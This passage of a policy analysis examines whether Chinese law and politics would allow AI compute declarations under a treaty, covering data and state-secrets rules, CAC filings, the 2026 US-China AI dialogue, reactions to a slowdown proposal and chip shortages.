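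In the AI talks of 2026, the foreign ministry has been less prominent than this pattern suggests. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led China's trade delegation, discussed AI with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new AI dialogue would first meet, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent" Chinese department without naming it, Wallstreetcn reported. The trade team may therefore be in charge for now, an arrangement that suits negotiating a deal between two governments but not collecting technical data every year.

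### What Chinese law allows

Several laws limit what officials and companies may send abroad. The table gives their key words in translation.

| Rule | Key words | What a treaty or new law would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Without official approval, nobody in China may give data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies" | Approve a fixed list of items in advance |
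| State Secrets Law, Article 13 | Covers matters whose leak "may harm" China's security and interests, including economic and scientific ones | Settle which figures are not secret, or create a protected channel for them |
| State Secrets Law, Article 64 | Protects other official information whose leak would have "certain adverse effects" | Exempt the declared items |
| Interim measures, Article 19 | Officials may not "unlawfully provide" companies' secrets to others | Make the transfer lawful and protect the information at the other end |

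Article 36 of the Data Security Law restricts companies but doesn't stop the state from sending data, so it would probably be the easiest rule to satisfy. A company that answers a foreign authority on its own can be fined up to five million yuan, 50 times the maximum for failing to file an algorithm. But the article also requires China's authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined or on the principle of "equality and reciprocity". It is also doubtful whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign law enforcement body. Even so, a company would want written approval before showing inspectors a server log.

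The State Secrets Law is a bigger obstacle because it gives officials wide discretion over what is secret. The national chip total would help a rival estimate how much computing power China could use for military purposes, even though one company's count might be harmless. The 2024 revision of the law requires agencies to protect data that become state secrets when combined, and a national declaration would combine such data. The government would have to decide beforehand which totals to release and in how much detail.

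The chemical convention shows that such rules need not prevent reporting. China adopted its first State Secrets Law in 1988, nine years before it joined the convention, and it still declares its chemical plants. The convention's annex on confidentiality lets a state mark the information it supplies as confidential, which the OPCW must protect, but other members can still see each state's annual declarations. For AI, China might insist that only the inspectorate's own staff see the raw figures, because the location of a large data centre is valuable to a foreign military.

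Companies' trade secrets raise a simpler problem. The duty of confidentiality in Article 19 bars officials only from leaking secrets or providing them "unlawfully", so a new law could permit the transfer. Officials would want that permission to be explicit, because supplying trade secrets unlawfully to foreign organisations has been an offence under China's Criminal Law since 2021. Serious cases carry a prison term of more than five years.

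Ratifying a treaty might not settle who can send the information abroad or on what terms. China's constitution has no general rule that a treaty overrides a conflicting law, and under Article 31 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law, carrying out treaties must not harm "sovereignty, security and public interests". An official could cite those words to withhold almost any figure. The general AI law that the government has promised would be a good place to list the items companies must declare, name the authority that sends them and state that sending them is lawful.

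### The censorship material in the files

Much of a generative AI filing records what the state wants chatbots not to say. The keyword library and the refusal questions are the clearest examples, and the annotation rules probably contain more. Together, these documents are a fairly practical guide to Chinese censorship and show what each company thinks officials will tolerate. The CAC has obvious reasons to keep them from foreigners, since publication would be embarrassing and a user who had the keyword list could more easily word prompts to avoid it.

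A compute declaration would need only the developer's name, a code for the model, the training compute, the dates, the chips and the data centre. None of these facts reveals a banned word or a political instruction. A full description of the training data might show which websites a company had excluded and why, but a treaty about compute would need only the number of tokens.

Tests of the model itself are harder to separate from censorship. Foreign testers using an account like the CAC's, without extra moderation, could ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown as easily as about viruses. The parties could agree on a fixed set of questions about biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, to be asked with a Chinese official present. China would lose little, since any foreigner with access to the public chatbot can already see what it refuses to discuss.

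The political papers would matter again if inspectors asked for the company's whole file because they suspected that someone had altered a declaration. Under the chemical convention, a state undergoing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. A Chinese official could likewise hand over the pages on compute and withhold the keyword list.

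It would be safer to keep compute filings separate from content reviews from the start. If China created a separate filing triggered by compute and sent it to the industry ministry, inspectors would have no reason to ask for the content review. Adding compute fields to the current CAC form would be quicker, but it would put the treaty's evidence in the same file as the censor's working papers. Western governments would probably prefer separate files too, since few would want to defend a treaty that appeared to endorse Chinese tests for political content.

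### The US-China talks of 2026

At the New York talks on 20 September, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not discussed there. Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and both governments published the results on 26 September.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is China's record of what the two countries agreed. The seventh item sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Associated Press called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement "light on details".

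The American record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announces the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quotes the fact sheet and notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Both points were still unexplained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel.

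Bessent had given a few more details in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. China's main experience of such testing is the CAC's review, which is built largely around political content. The Chinese side would have to either explain that procedure or offer something else, such as TC260's framework on severe risks.

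Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement, so the two governments may describe the result differently.

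None of this includes reporting on models or compute. Neither government's account of September or November mentions a list of models, notice of training runs, a count of chips or a declaration of data centres. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting reports any result from the November dialogue.

The incident channel comes closest to a reporting duty, and at least one Chinese outlet wants to make it stricter. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three possible subjects for the November dialogue between China and the US. The first was a shared scale of AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if it failed to do so. The third was a wider discussion in which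 more countries had a say. Citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations, the account says the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November, but it doesn't claim that they had adopted this list.

Rules of that kind would differ greatly from declarations, because a state reports an incident only after something has gone wrong but declares its activities every year. They would still require some of the same groundwork. Each side would need an office that could receive a message at night and a domestic duty on companies to report trouble, and the two sides would need a common way to name a model. The CAC has part of this already, since its 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents give companies only hours to report serious ones. But a dangerous failure may well begin in a model that a developer uses only internally. The filings don't cover such models, so the CAC could receive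 an American question about a Chinese model it didn't know about.

### What Chinese officials and experts think about limits

In September 2026 Chinese officials rejected the best-known proposal to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, had published an essay on 12 September calling on developers to slow down. He also asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China and to act against Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American models. The foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes that phrase to Beijing itself.

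Experts in the *Global Times* made a similar argument. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei admitted a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. This criticism is fair and applies to any treaty that one side proposes while tightening sanctions on the other. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua was more cynical. "No company will actually slow down," he told Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute for international trade, criticised American thinking as zero-sum but wanted the major economies to coordinate.

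These reactions don't show that China would refuse every limit. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that official criticism focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talked about China, and only lightly on the idea of slowing down. They found more scepticism than rejection in the wider technology and policy community, where many people doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that the plan could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said in conversations that they were increasingly concerned about the risks of the most advanced models and interested in slowing development as one response.

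That last finding matters most for a treaty, but it is hard to weigh. The conversations were private, and Sheehan and Zhuang add that the wider community is in no way embracing the idea. Someone can also favour a slower pace without wanting to send chip figures to foreigners. Still, policy advisers in China seldom contradict the foreign ministry in public, so a change of mind would probably appear first in private conversations.

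*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a change. Singer thinks the official reaction reflected the state of relations with Washington and may not last once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The foreign ministry's tone had already softened by 28 September, when its spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue. He also stressed the central role of the United Nations, as Xinhua reported in Japanese. China may therefore accept reporting to an international body more readily than reporting to the United States alone.

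### Chip shortages and what the United States would report

China has a practical reason to avoid compute declarations, because they would show how short of advanced chips it is. Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, that they were ordering few of them, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but a full Chinese declaration would let Washington check his claim and see which export controls were working and which Chinese companies had evaded them.

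The danger for China is immediate because on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A developer that declared a training run in such a data centre could lose access to it within weeks, and declaring smuggled chips would be even worse. The talks have so far avoided chip controls, which were outside the September discussions. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two countries left them unresolved in November.

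China couldn't hide the shortage by leaving the number of chips off the form, because a run's total compute and dates are enough to estimate that number. The estimate of about 146,000 chips for the invented firm used those figures. An American analyst could make the same calculation for every declared run and estimate how much computing power China's leading developers have.

States could report ranges instead of exact figures. Under the chemical convention, they declare the output of Schedule 3 chemicals only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If the invented firm declared only that its 120-day run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, the analyst's estimate would range from about 29,000 to 290,000 chips. This would be enough for a first exchange of information, but not for a treaty that capped runs at, say, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the analyst couldn't tell whether the firm had exceeded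 the cap. Checking compliance would require exact figures, and China would be unlikely to give them without a promise that the United States wouldn't use them to enforce its export controls.

China would also ask what it would get in return, and the United States currently has little to offer. No federal law has required developers to report training compute since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The United States also has no equivalent of the CAC's list of reviewed services. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

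In a fair exchange, both sides would report the same facts: runs above the same threshold, the data centres that carried them out, and models that developers use only internally. American companies would probably object most to reporting their internal models, which are among their most valuable secrets. Congress would have to require the reports and protect them. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example to follow, because it shields companies' information from freedom-of-information requests but lets the government pass it to the OPCW.

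Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to 玉渊谭天 that California could act before the federal government and build trust with China. The state has information it could share, because its 2025 law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. But the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. California could compare methods with Chinese officials and publish its own figures, but it couldn't promise China a declaration on behalf of the United States.
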